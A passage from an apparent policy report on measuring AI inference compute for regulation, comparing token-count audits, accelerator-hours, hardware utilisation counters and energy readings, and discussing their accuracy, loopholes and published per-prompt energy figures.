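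This caught an average of 94.7% of cases in which the provider had added three invented tokens for every real one, but only 40.1% when 10% of the tokens were false. The relevance test also wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine passages, because real reasoning can drift off topic. An honest provider that failed the whole audit might have to show the customer the reasoning it wanted to keep private.

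For visible text, a statistical test can catch much smaller lies. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, have an auditor send prompts and estimate how many tokens the model would normally use to write each answer. The auditor keeps a score M that starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

new M = old M × (1 + λ × (reported tokens − expected tokens))

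If the provider is honest, the differences average out and the score doesn't tend to rise. The auditor flags the provider if the score passes 20, which happens at most 5% of the time when the provider is honest. The constant λ controls how strongly the score reacts to each difference. For one small Llama model, λ was 0.07, so a provider that added one token to every answer would multiply the score by about 1.07 each time and, ignoring chance variation, pass 20 after 45 answers. In the experiments, the test needed fewer than about 70 answers to flag a dishonest provider, and it never flagged an honest one.

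Those experiments used simulated providers running small open models. The auditor also needs the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, which companies guard closely. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite Article 74(13) of the EU AI Act as a precedent for this kind of access. That article lets authorities see the source code of high-risk systems when other evidence has proved insufficient, but it is hard to read as a right to test every chatbot's probabilities.

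*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that dishonest providers can defeat audits that depend on the providers' own evidence, and argues that token counts must be based on evidence they do not control.

TokenProv, a more recent design described in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), tries to supply some of that evidence. The customer's software, any reseller and the provider all sign a record when they hand a request over. The auditor checks that every request the provider accepted has exactly one receipt on the bill. To tie the token count to the computation, the provider uses either a protected area of its hardware or a cryptographic proof, which it can produce later if someone requests an audit. The version with signed receipts alone added 54–66 milliseconds to each request and had 94–107% of an ordinary system's throughput. In tests, the auditor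 rejected all 1,600 fraudulent queries.

TokenProv works because the parties don't trust each other. If a reseller leaves a request off the bill, the provider still holds a signed record of it. But when a company runs its own agents on its own models, it holds all the keys, and nobody else has a copy of the records.

These audits also look mainly for overcounting, because they are meant to protect customers from being billed for too many tokens. A company near a legal threshold would want to undercount. For paid traffic, the incentive to bill for more tokens conflicts with the incentive to report fewer, which helps the regulator. If a company bills its customers for 10 trillion tokens but reports 6 trillion to the authorities, its customers' billing records are evidence of the discrepancy. Internal use and free products have no such check.

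### Privacy and audited totals

A regulator that collected records of individual requests would learn a lot about people. The records contain no prompts, but they can still link a customer to times, models and amounts of work. Ansari notes that monitoring each query affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

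To estimate operations, regulators need only monthly token totals for each model, split into new input, cached input, reasoning and other output. These totals would reveal almost nothing about any one user. Providers already compute such totals for each customer, so they can easily add them up.

Someone still has to check the totals against some of the underlying records. An auditor who arrives at the end of the year can't recount most of the text, because providers don't keep it long enough. According to Ansari, by default OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and Google keeps its for 90, and OpenAI lets some customers opt out of storage altogether.

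Financial auditors write to a sample of a company's customers and ask what they owe. An auditor of token counts could similarly ask a sample of customers for their own usage totals and compare these with the provider's ledger. No one would have to disclose a prompt, and customers could agree in advance to take part.

A regulator can use total token counts to cap a company's inference or track how fast that inference grows, but not to apply a threshold to each task. For a per-task threshold, the company could report how many requests in a month used more than, say, a million output tokens, without saying who sent them. But to find a large task that an agent had split into many requests, the company would have to link those requests, which is much closer to the monitoring that privacy advocates object to.

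## Measuring accelerator-hours and hardware counters

Billing records miss free products and a company's own use of its models, but all of that work runs on chips. A regulator could count the chips, record how long they ran and estimate how much of their capacity was used. The number of chips and their hours are fairly easy to check, but the capacity used is much harder to measure, because a chip generating text can appear fully busy while doing less than 1% of the arithmetic it can do.

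### From chips and hours to operations

The European Commission's hardware-based method for training works for inference too:

operations = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

An H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If 1,000 of them run for 24 hours, the total depends on utilisation as follows:

| Utilisation | FLOP in 24 hours | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
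| 100% | 8.5 × 10²² | 117 days |
| 40% | 3.4 × 10²² | 293 days |
| 5% | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 6.4 years |

Every row represents the same 24,000 accelerator-hours.

In training, a reasonable guess at utilisation is unlikely to be off by more than a factor of a few. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia staff, describes 35–50% as healthy for training, although a group of Nvidia's own clusters averaged only about 20%. Utilisation varies far more in inference.

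### Why writing answers waits on memory

Memory bandwidth limits decode speed, and how much this lowers utilisation depends on the chip. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the H100 that can do 835 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 3.9 trillion bytes per second. It has to do about 214 operations for every byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy.

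Decoding for one user performs about one useful operation per byte read from memory, which limits it to roughly 0.5% of the chip's peak rate. Serving 64 users at once raises the limit to about 30%.

Reading each user's cache usually lowers the real figure. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) works through a case with 64 simultaneous requests and about 11 operations per byte. On Nvidia's H20, which needs 74 operations per byte to be fully busy, using 80% of the memory bandwidth gives 12% arithmetic utilisation. The same workload on Siavashi and colleagues' H100 would reach about 4%. A regulator therefore can't apply a utilisation figure measured on one chip to another.

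A chip can run well below even its memory limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models with 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one request at a time. On an H100, each token took roughly three to five times as long as it would have if reading from memory had been the only delay. *SLIM* (2026) ran Mistral-7B with up to 256 requests at once. Memory was then close to its limit, but the chip's matrix units were active less than 30% of the time on average.

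Siavashi and colleagues profiled four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In the main matrix multiplications, the chip's throughput counter averaged 92% of peak when the chip processed new prompts and 7.9% when it generated answers for up to eight users. When nearly all of the prompt was already in the cache, the average for prompt processing was 22.6%. A company could therefore change its utilisation considerably by keeping caches for longer.

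People who plan data centres often assume a fixed utilisation figure. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), which describes a planning tool, includes a simple model that assumes 45% for prefill and 30% for decode on an H100. Those may be sensible averages for a busy service, but if the chips were serving one user at a time, the decode estimate would be at least 60 times too high.

### What the counters record

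A regulator could ask for readings from the chips instead of assuming a utilisation. An H100 contains 132 processors, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Each has matrix units, called Tensor Cores, that do nearly all of a language model's arithmetic. Hardware counters record how often the multiprocessors and their Tensor Cores are active.

The best-known reading is also the least useful here. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time in which at least one kernel, a small program on the chip, was running. Nvidia's *Profiling*, the documentation for its data-centre monitoring software, defines several more specific readings:

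| Reading | What it records | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Time with any program running | One busy processor out of 132 is enough for 100% |
| Processor activity | Time in which each processor has work, averaged over all of them | Work that is waiting for memory counts as active |
| Tensor activity | Clock cycles in which the matrix units are active | Includes padding and does not identify the number format |
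| Memory activity | Clock cycles in which data moves to or from memory | Does not measure arithmetic |

Tensor activity is the closest to arithmetic utilisation, but it is a share of clock cycles, and chips slow their clocks to limit heat and power. During one long multiplication on an H100, Pedersen and colleagues saw the clock vary between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz. They therefore correct for clock speed:

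utilisation ≈ tensor activity × actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed

If an H100's matrix units are active for 50% of cycles and the clock averages 1,500 MHz out of a possible 1,830, utilisation is 41%. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, that comes to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. The rest of the chip can run at 1,980 MHz, and using that figure as the maximum would underestimate the total by 8%.

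A profiler, a tool that programmers use to find slow code, can count the instructions themselves. In its 2025 validation tests, *Pagoda*, a study of energy use on small AI devices, counts each addition or multiplication once and each instruction that does both twice. It multiplies the count of matrix instructions by 2,048, the number of operations per instruction on Nvidia's Ampere chips, which came before the H100. *Counting Without Running* (2025) warns that such counts also depend on the chip and its software, which may break a division into several smaller operations. This shouldn't matter much for language models, since they do few divisions compared with matrix multiplications.

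Profilers slow programs down, so they are better for spot checks than for permanent monitoring. The monitoring software takes a reading every second by default. Nvidia describes its overhead as low, and Pedersen and colleagues call it negligible, but these descriptions come from the manufacturer, not from independent measurements.

### How accurate the readings are

Pedersen and colleagues ran 3,500 matrix multiplications of random sizes on Nvidia's H100s and next-generation GB200s. They knew exactly how many operations each required, so they could calculate the true utilisation. The counters were usually slightly too high because they included padding, and correcting for it took a separate run with a profiler.

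They also compared counters with the utilisation reported by 608 real training jobs on H100s. The averages were almost identical, at 25.0% and 25.1%, but the two figures for an individual job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. The correlation across all 608 jobs was 0.53. The paper's abstract reports 0.78, which excludes 82 jobs whose training software used a wrong formula.

In one of the worst disagreements, the software reported 54% utilisation for a job on 288 chips, while the counters indicated 26%. The software had assumed that part of the model was much wider than it was. Once the researchers corrected the formula, reported utilisation fell to 18%, below the counter-based figure. Honest engineers can evidently make large errors when they calculate utilisation from a model's design, which is a good reason to require a hardware estimate as well.

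In another training run, the counters indicated 34% and the software 26%, mostly because the software did not count calculations that the chips repeated to save memory. The Commission excludes these repeated calculations, so a company that relied on its counters would have reported about 31% too much compute.

In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (2026), Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University independently checked two processor readings from Nvidia's newer monitoring interface. They ran scientific programs on H100s and compared the readings with a profiler's results. Correcting for clock speed and idle time removed most of the error.

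| Test | Workload | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedersen and colleagues, H100 and GB200 | Matrix multiplications, uncorrected for padding | 0.6 to 3.5 points |
| Same | Same, corrected | 0.1 to 1.2 points |
| Pedersen and colleagues, H100 | 608 training jobs | 6.2 points |
| Wassermann and colleagues, H100 | Scientific programs, raw readings | 28.4 and 8.7 points |
| Same | Same, corrected for clock speed and idle time | 2.3 and 1.0 points |

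None of these workloads is language-model inference, where errors in percentage points are a bigger problem because utilisation can be low. A two-point error changes the total by 4% at 50% utilisation, but by 40% at 5% utilisation.

Padding is also much worse in inference. Siavashi and colleagues explain that the H100's 16-bit matrix instruction always works on 64 rows, and in decode each user's token fills one row. With one user, the other 63 rows contain zeros, which the counter records as work. In one multiplication they profiled, the counter showed 6.9% of the chip's peak rate, but the useful arithmetic was only 0.11%. In general, the counter overstated useful arithmetic 64-fold with one user and eightfold with eight.

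They used a profiler's counter for overall processor throughput, which differs from the tensor activity reading. But the matrix units determine the throughput in these multiplications, so the tensor activity reading probably also includes the padding.

Suppose the 1,000 H100s in the first example have a reading of 7.9% for a day while each serves four users. The regulator would calculate 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, of which about 4.2 × 10²⁰ is useful. The larger number is right if the rule counts executed operations, because the chips did multiply all those zeros, but it is 16 times too high if the rule counts only required operations. Correcting it requires knowing how many tokens each chip processed together at each moment, which only the software that runs the model records.

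### Four bits or sixteen

Chips work faster with less precise numbers. An H100's peak speed doubles to 1,978 trillion operations per second when it uses 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. A GB200's theoretical peak is four times as high with 4-bit numbers (10,000 trillion) as with 16-bit numbers (2,500 trillion). In Pedersen and colleagues' tests on large matrices, 4-bit multiplication was about 3.4 times as fast as 16-bit.

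Tensor activity is reported as a percentage whatever the number format, so 50% on a GB200 can mean 1,250 trillion or 5,000 trillion operations per second. The regulator has to ask the company which format it used, and may need a breakdown by format if the model mixes several.

Structured sparsity can double the quoted peak again. If at least two of every four weights are zero, in a pattern the chip supports, the chip can skip the zeros, and manufacturers often quote a peak that counts the skipped operations. For Siavashi and colleagues' H100, this raises the 16-bit peak from 835 to 1,671 trillion FLOP/s, although the models they tested got no benefit from sparsity. For the standard H100, a quoted peak of about 1,979 trillion FLOP/s could be for 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity or 16-bit arithmetic with it. Regulators who asked only for "peak FLOP/s" on a reporting form would receive both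 kinds of figure.

US export controls account for number formats by multiplying a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. The result is called total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because it runs twice as fast with half the bits. A GB200 scores about 40,000 with 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

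Weighting operations by bit length works well for comparing chips but would create a loophole in a rule on inference. If a company converted its model from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, the model could give much the same answers with the same number of operations, but its weighted total would fall by 75%. It seems better to count all operations equally, as the Commission does, and use bit-length weighting only for capacity.

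### Converting a mixed fleet

Companies own several kinds of chip, so a total in accelerator-hours needs a conversion rate. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Dean and Larsen propose that companies convert their chip-hours into such a unit and publish the ratios they use.

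Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s and 1,000 GB200s, and uses 200 of the GB200s for research that makes its models more capable. Its total and its research share depend on the weighting:

| Weighting | H100-equivalents | Research share |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip counts as one | 2,000 | 10.0% |
| 16-bit peak, or bit-length weighting | 3,528 | 14.3% |
| Peak in each chip's fastest format | 6,056 | 16.7% |

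The totals in the last two rows differ by 72%, and the rows fall on opposite sides of the 15% research cap that Larsen and Dean consider. Publishing the ratios would let outsiders notice this, but a regulator would have to set the same ratios for every company to prevent each from choosing the most convenient set.

The same problem affects comparisons between countries. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200 to China would reduce the US advantage in AI computing to between 1.2-fold and 6.7-fold. Where it falls in that range depends on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic, which newer chips speed up but the H200 does not.

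Converting chips to H100-equivalents by peak arithmetic can also misstate their capacity for inference. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. But its memory is about 1.4 times as fast, so it can generate text about 1.4 times as fast when memory speed is the limit. Other companies' chips differ in further ways, and the counter tests above used only Nvidia's. A company that also runs models on Google's or Amazon's chips would need separate tests for those.

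### Who controls the readings

A reading passes through several layers before it reaches a regulator. The chip's circuits record activity, firmware (the built-in software that operates the chip) makes it available, and the driver passes it to a monitoring program, which writes it to the operator's database. The H100 checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware when it starts, so the firmware would be difficult to change. The operator controls most of the other layers and could simply edit the database.

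Readings can also be missing for legitimate reasons. According to Nvidia's documentation, reading the counters requires administrator rights, and an administrator can pause collection for a whole machine so that a profiler can use the same counters. While collection is paused, the software returns blank values.

Confidential computing, which protects customers' data from the machine's owner, causes a bigger gap in the readings. In this mode, Nvidia disables all the H100's performance counters, because somebody could use them to infer what the chip is processing. Nvidia's *Secure AI Operations Guide* still lists Nsight Systems, one of its profilers, among the tools the mode blocks. A company could therefore stop the readings by turning on a security feature that many of its customers want.

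Renting chips divides control further. A customer who rents whole machines may run its own driver and monitoring software, while the cloud company controls the building and the physical chips. Either may be able to interrupt the readings, so a regulator would need to know which one is responsible.

One defence would be to treat a missing reading as 100% utilisation. At a site that averaged 5% utilisation, blank readings for 1% of chip-hours would then add about 20% to the total, so the operator would have a strong reason to keep the counters on. But sites that use confidential computing would need an exception or another way to report.

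Operators can also manipulate the counters without changing the software. A chip that multiplies random numbers has high tensor activity, just like one that does useful work. Under a cap on research as a share of all operations, a company could run pointless multiplications on its customer-facing chips until the research share fell below the limit. It would pay for the extra electricity but wouldn't have to give up any research.

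### How ready the hardware is

In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 hardware mechanisms, seven of them for monitoring, as currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no new research), requiring R&D, or speculative. Ansari based the ratings on a literature review and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

| Monitoring mechanism | Ansari's rating |
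|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Currently deployable |
| Recognising AI workloads from their activity | Currently deployable with cooperative operators, near-term against evasion |
| Identity checks on customers who rent chips | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection, near-term for identifying AI |
| On-chip compute metering | Requires R&D |
| Chip location tracking | Near-term in software, requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
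| Chip registry and supply-chain tracking | Near-term, with trade-data analysis currently deployable |

Billing records already include the number and type of chips and the hours that a customer held them. They don't cover chips that a company owns and runs itself, so they would miss much of the compute of firms such as Google.

Ansari compares three designs for on-chip metering. One would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that decreases as the chip computes. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but each would be physically exposed. Another would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip. This design would be easier to protect, but nobody has yet worked out how much it would slow the chip.

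The cheapest option is to adapt the existing counters. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile operator, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and made them accessible through firmware. The paper suggests using them for domestic rules where companies cooperate, and using enclosed processors for international agreements.

By one estimate, full on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread enough. If chip companies started now, it would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A rule that takes effect before then has to rely on records or on the counters that chips already have.

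### Hours or counters

Accelerator-hours are much easier to audit than counters. An inspector can compare a company's reported hours with purchase records, cloud invoices and the number of chips in the building. The inspector doesn't have to trust firmware, and the number format doesn't matter unless the company has to convert hours on one type of chip to hours on another.

However, an hour counts the same whatever the chip is doing. Dean and Larsen would report idle compute separately, including spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. This excludes chips that are switched off or unused, but a chip that spends nearly all its time waiting for memory still counts as fully used.

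Whether a rule counts accelerator-hours or operations can greatly change its effect. Suppose a company uses 15% of its accelerator-hours for research at 40% utilisation and the rest for customers at 5%. Research then accounts for 59% of its operations. If a 15% cap applied to operations instead, the company could use only about 2% of its accelerator-hours for research at the same utilisation rates. Accelerator-hours seem the better unit for such a cap, because they measure the scarce resource the company has to divide, and running pointless multiplications doesn't change them.

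Chip-hours give only an upper limit on the FLOP used. If the chips average 5% utilisation, that limit is 20 times too high. An operator could fit a sizeable training run into the unused capacity without adding any chip-hours, and an inspector who checked only the hours would not detect it.

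## Measuring energy, and why published figures disagree

Chip-hours and hardware counters both come from records or software that the operator controls, but the power company measures electricity with its own meter at the site, which gives a regulator a figure that the operator didn't produce. Energy readings are also fairly accurate, and with care, a chip's own sensor usually comes within about 10% of an independent meter. Much larger disagreements arise when people include different equipment in the total or try to estimate the number of operations from the energy used.

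### The sensor on the chip

Most of Nvidia's AI chips measure their own power. The current passes through a small resistor, the voltage across it indicates the size of the current, and a program called nvidia-smi displays the result. Nvidia's documentation gave the error as ±5 watts. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested these readings on more than 70 chips from 12 generations. They ran a program that switched between heavy work and rest at fixed intervals, so they knew when the power should rise and fall. For the 20 or so chips they could physically access, they also put an external meter between the power supply and the chip and recorded 5,000 readings a second.

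On the A100 and H100, nvidia-smi produced a new value every 100 milliseconds, but each value covered only the last 25 milliseconds. The sensor therefore did not measure 75% of the running time, and readings for one short program on an A100 ranged from 80 to 200 watts. When the load was steady, the error was about 5% of the reading, or 35 watts on a 700-watt chip.

Yang and colleagues then measured the energy of nine ordinary programs. When they ran each program once and relied on the displayed readings, the error averaged 39%. They reduced it to 5% by repeating each program for at least five seconds, adding short delays so that the sensor caught different parts of the work, and discarding the earliest readings.

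This matters more to researchers who time short programs than to regulators. A data centre runs for months, so the sensor takes a fair sample of the work unless the work repeats in step with it. The remaining 5% error varies from chip to chip and probably comes from the resistors. Yang and colleagues found no pattern by model or manufacturer, so in a fleet of thousands much of the error should cancel out. For a single chip, comparing the sensor with an external meter and correcting for the difference removes nearly all of it.

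Nvidia's newer chips also keep a running total of energy used. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the difference between two readings of this total, because the ordinary power reading is a one-second average that blurs short bursts. A regulator couldn't rely on two readings taken a month apart, because the total resets to zero whenever someone reloads the driver, which the chip's operator can do.

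The program that collects power readings can introduce more error than the sensor. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a calibrated laboratory meter to the power supplies of a server with four H100s and trained 500 image-recognition models on one of the chips. For each pass through the training data, which lasted about 12 seconds, they compared the meter's energy measurement with the one from nvidia-smi, the program that collected the chip's readings. The correlation was only 0.64, because in 39% of the passes nvidia-smi returned ten readings or fewer instead of more than a hundred. When they collected the readings through the software library that nvidia-smi uses, the correlation rose to 0.99.

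Over whole training runs, nvidia-smi's readings also reached a correlation of 0.99, but they were still too low. The median run used 67 watt-hours, and the median error was 8.3 watt-hours, or about 12%. A high correlation shows that two instruments' readings rise and fall together, which isn't enough for a legal limit.

AMD's chips have a similar gap for a different reason. McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*, compared sensors on up to 512 chips in Frontier, an American supercomputer. Sensors inside the chip package consistently read about 9% lower than a meter on the circuit board. The board meter sits before the last voltage conversion, which loses some power as heat, so both instruments could be right. On a second machine, two of every four chips shared a supply line with network cards, and the researchers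 had to subtract 30 watts for each card.

Simple bookkeeping can cause errors too. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026), which benchmarks Nvidia's B200 and B300, recorded the power of only one chip even when several were working. One column in its data files divides the whole group's output by that one chip's power, so a run on eight chips looks eight times as efficient as it was. The study includes a warning about the column and doesn't use it for its own results, but a company filling in a form for a regulator could easily make the same mistake.

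An inspector who distrusts the built-in sensors could bring a separate one. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) describes an open design for a sensor that takes 20,000 readings a second and costs less than €100 in parts. It fits plug-in cards, but the H100s in large clusters usually mount directly on the server's board and would need a different sensor design.

### From the chip to the building

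An AI chip's sensor measures only the chip and its own memory. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) took readings from every part of a server with two of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. While running a coding agent, the server drew 1,406 watts. The two AI chips used 785 watts, the ordinary processors 333 and the main memory 14. The other 274 went to fans, power conversion and smaller parts. Across all the workloads, the AI chips' sensors missed 41–45% of the server's energy. The total came from the server's built-in sensor, and the researchers had no external meter to check it against.

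Multiplying the chip reading by a fixed factor doesn't work well across models. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) used a simple regression to predict a system's total energy from its chip readings. The average error ranged from 28.5% to 44.2%, depending on the model.

Kocher and colleagues found that CodeCarbon, which many researchers use to estimate emissions, did better only because two large errors nearly cancelled. The tool assumes that memory draws 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes, so it allowed 750 watts for their server's memory, which actually drew 12. But it also left out about 800 watts that the server used outside its processors, memory and AI chips. Its total was therefore only 10.3% too low, but it could be much further off on a server with less memory.

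Server readings are more complete but harder to assign to a job. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports such readings from two computing clusters. On a server that several users shared, the reading was about 11 times the job's energy. On a server reserved for one job, it was still 3.9 times the chip's own reading, mostly because it included seven other AI chips that were idle.

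| Lower reading | Higher reading | Equipment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| nvidia-smi | Laboratory meter | H100 server (Kocher and colleagues) | About 12% low |
| Sensor in the chip package | Meter on the circuit board | AMD MI250X (McDaniel and colleagues) | About 9% low |
| AI chips | Whole server | Two Blackwell chips (Luo and colleagues) | 41–45% low |
| One working AI chip | Whole server | Seven other chips idle (*Minibatch persistency, eight years later*) | 74% low |

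A building also uses energy for cooling and lighting, and loses some in its own power equipment. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy of the whole site divided by the energy of its computing equipment. *ePACT* (2026), a study of how to keep AI services within an energy budget, estimates the AI chips' energy from the site meter by dividing the site's energy by the expected PUE and subtracting the expected use of all other computing equipment. If a site uses 1,100 kilowatt-hours in an hour and its PUE is 1.1, the computing equipment used 1,000. If its servers resemble those of Luo and colleagues, the AI chips used roughly 570. The site meter may be accurate to 2%, but the figure for the chips depends on a guess about what is inside the servers.

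### What companies publish per prompt

The best-known energy figures are for a single prompt, and they depend heavily on the system boundary. A Google study published in August 2025 put the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours. Of this, 0.14 went to active AI chips, 0.06 to the host machines' processors and memory, 0.02 to idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and 0.02 to cooling and other overheads.

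Google also calculated 0.10 watt-hours using a narrower method, meant to resemble earlier studies, that counted only active AI chips. People who quote Google's paper can therefore get different ratios of the full total to the chips' energy. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) gives 1.7, which is 0.24 divided by 0.14, while dividing by 0.10 gives 2.4.

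Two months earlier, Sam Altman had written in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. He didn't say how OpenAI had calculated this or what it included. In July 2025 the French company Mistral published a life-cycle study of its Large 2 model that included hardware manufacturing. The company estimated that a 400-token answer caused 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide emissions and used 45 millilitres of water, but gave no figure for electricity.

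Outsiders have reached similar numbers by calculation. In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a typical GPT-4o query uses about 0.3 watt-hours. It assumed 100 billion active parameters and a 500-token answer, which takes 10¹⁴ FLOP. At 10% utilisation, an H100 does that in about a second, and Epoch AI allowed roughly 1,050 watts for the chip and its share of the server and building. The energy figure is calculated from an operation count and a guess about utilisation, so nobody can use it to check either.

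In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2026) estimated energy use from published data on speed and power. Their 2025 preprint gave a median of 0.34 watt-hours per query for large models, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.18 and 0.67. For queries that took 15 times as many tokens, the median rose to 4.3 watt-hours.

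Measurements from 2026 are higher still for long reasoning. Luo and colleagues found that a 27-billion-parameter model with reasoning switched on used an average of 87 watt-hours per competition mathematics problem, about 360 times Google's figure. The difference is partly due to length, since the model wrote 10,506 tokens per problem, but mostly due to running one problem at a time. At the energy per token the same server used when busy, each problem would have taken about 2.7 watt-hours.

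Yang and Armour measured the energy use of 86 open models while keeping their chips busy. Among the configurations that scored at least 80% on competition mathematics, the AI chips alone used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer.

| Figure | Energy | What it describes | Idle capacity | Host machines | Cooling | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, full boundary | 0.24 Wh | Median text prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not published |
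| Google, narrow boundary | 0.10 Wh | Median text prompt | No | No | No | Not published |
| Altman | 0.34 Wh | "Average" query | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mistral | None published | One answer | Not itemised | Not itemised | Not itemised | 400 tokens |
| Epoch AI | 0.3 Wh | Assumed typical query | No | Yes | Yes | 500 tokens |
| Oviedo and colleagues, preprint | 0.34 Wh | Median estimate for large models | Only through assumed utilisation | Yes | Yes | Varies |
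| Luo and colleagues | 87 Wh | Mean mathematics problem, run alone | No | Yes | Server fans only | 10,506 tokens |
| Yang and Armour | 1.5–50 Wh | Correct mathematics answer | No | No | No | Varies |

The agreement among the figures around 0.3 watt-hours is weaker evidence than it looks. Google's is a median, Altman's is an average of something he didn't define, and Epoch AI's depends on a round number for utilisation. Google's and OpenAI's figures would no longer seem to agree if Google had counted only active chips, or if it turned out that OpenAI had counted only active chips.

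### Objections and replies

Critics of Altman's figure, such as the AI and climate researcher Sasha Luccioni, objected that nobody could check it without knowing how it was calculated. They also asked what counted as an average query, and whether that included image generation. OpenAI hasn't published a calculation that would settle these questions.

Google's study gave more detail, so it drew more detailed criticism. Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, who study the resources that computing uses, objected that its water figure left out the water consumed by power stations and that its carbon figure relied on the company's purchases of clean energy. Neither objection affects the study's energy figure of 0.24 watt-hours. The more relevant gaps here are that Google didn't say how long the median answer was or how many prompts it handled, and that the energy figure excludes images, video and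 training.

In its paper, Google defends using the median on the grounds that a few unusually demanding prompts would distort an average, and notes that it counted idle machines, host processors and cooling, which many earlier estimates had ignored. Both points are reasonable if the aim is to tell users how much energy a typical question uses. But a regulator who wants the total has to multiply the number of prompts by the mean, and the demanding prompts matter most to that total. Luo and colleagues measured 830 watt-hours for one coding task by an agent running alone on a server. If one request in a hundred used that much and the rest used 0.24 watt-hours, the median would still be 0.24 watt-hours, but the mean would be 8.5.

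Mistral called its study a first approximation. The company said that no standards existed for such calculations and that it had to estimate the impact of making the chips because their manufacturers hadn't published reliable data.

A regulator who multiplied the published energy per query by the number of prompts would miss nearly all of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 watt-hours each, they would need an average of 35 megawatts. OpenAI put its computing capacity at about 600 megawatts in 2024 and 1,900 in 2025, so the prompts would take up roughly 6% of the earlier figure and 2% of the later one. The rest presumably went to training, research, business customers, spare capacity and anything else that an "average query" leaves out.

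Per-prompt figures also go out of date as people change how they use models. Yang and Armour found that turning on reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. In very long answers, tokens near the end took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those near the start, because long texts take up memory, leaving room for fewer users at once. Token counts don't reliably indicate energy use either. Two of Google's small open models wrote nearly the same number of tokens on the tests, but one used 23 times as much energy.

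### Standards and reporting duties

PUE has an international standard, ISO/IEC 30134-2, and data centres have used it for years. Kocher and colleagues cite an industry average of 1.58 for 2020, while Google reports about 1.09 for its own sites. But PUE does not measure what the computers do. A site that uses 10 megawatts for computing and 1 megawatt for cooling and losses has a PUE of 1.10. If the operator switches off 2 megawatts of idle servers and the overhead stays the same, the site saves energy but its PUE rises to 1.125.

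MLPerf Power comes closer to what a regulator needs. It is a voluntary benchmark from an industry consortium. Companies run fixed tasks to a required accuracy while an external analyser measures the whole system's power draw. The paper that introduced it reports 1,841 measurements from 60 systems. Fixed tasks make the results comparable, but a manufacturer can tune its machine for the test, and the test doesn't reflect how a customer will run the machine.

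Benchmarks also differ in their test conditions. The AI Energy Score, another public rating, measures energy use while serving one request at a time. Yang and Armour found that seven configurations used an average of 6.6 times as much energy per token under this condition as on busy chips, with a range from 2.9 to 18.5. A company could report honestly under either method and still choose the one that gave it the more favorable figure.

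International standards bodies haven't settled how to measure AI's energy use. ISO/IEC 21031, published in 2024, sets out how to calculate software's carbon emissions per unit of use but lets the company choose the unit. ISO/IEC TR 20226, a 2025 technical report, discusses the environmental effects of AI systems but, like all ISO/IEC technical reports, contains no requirements.

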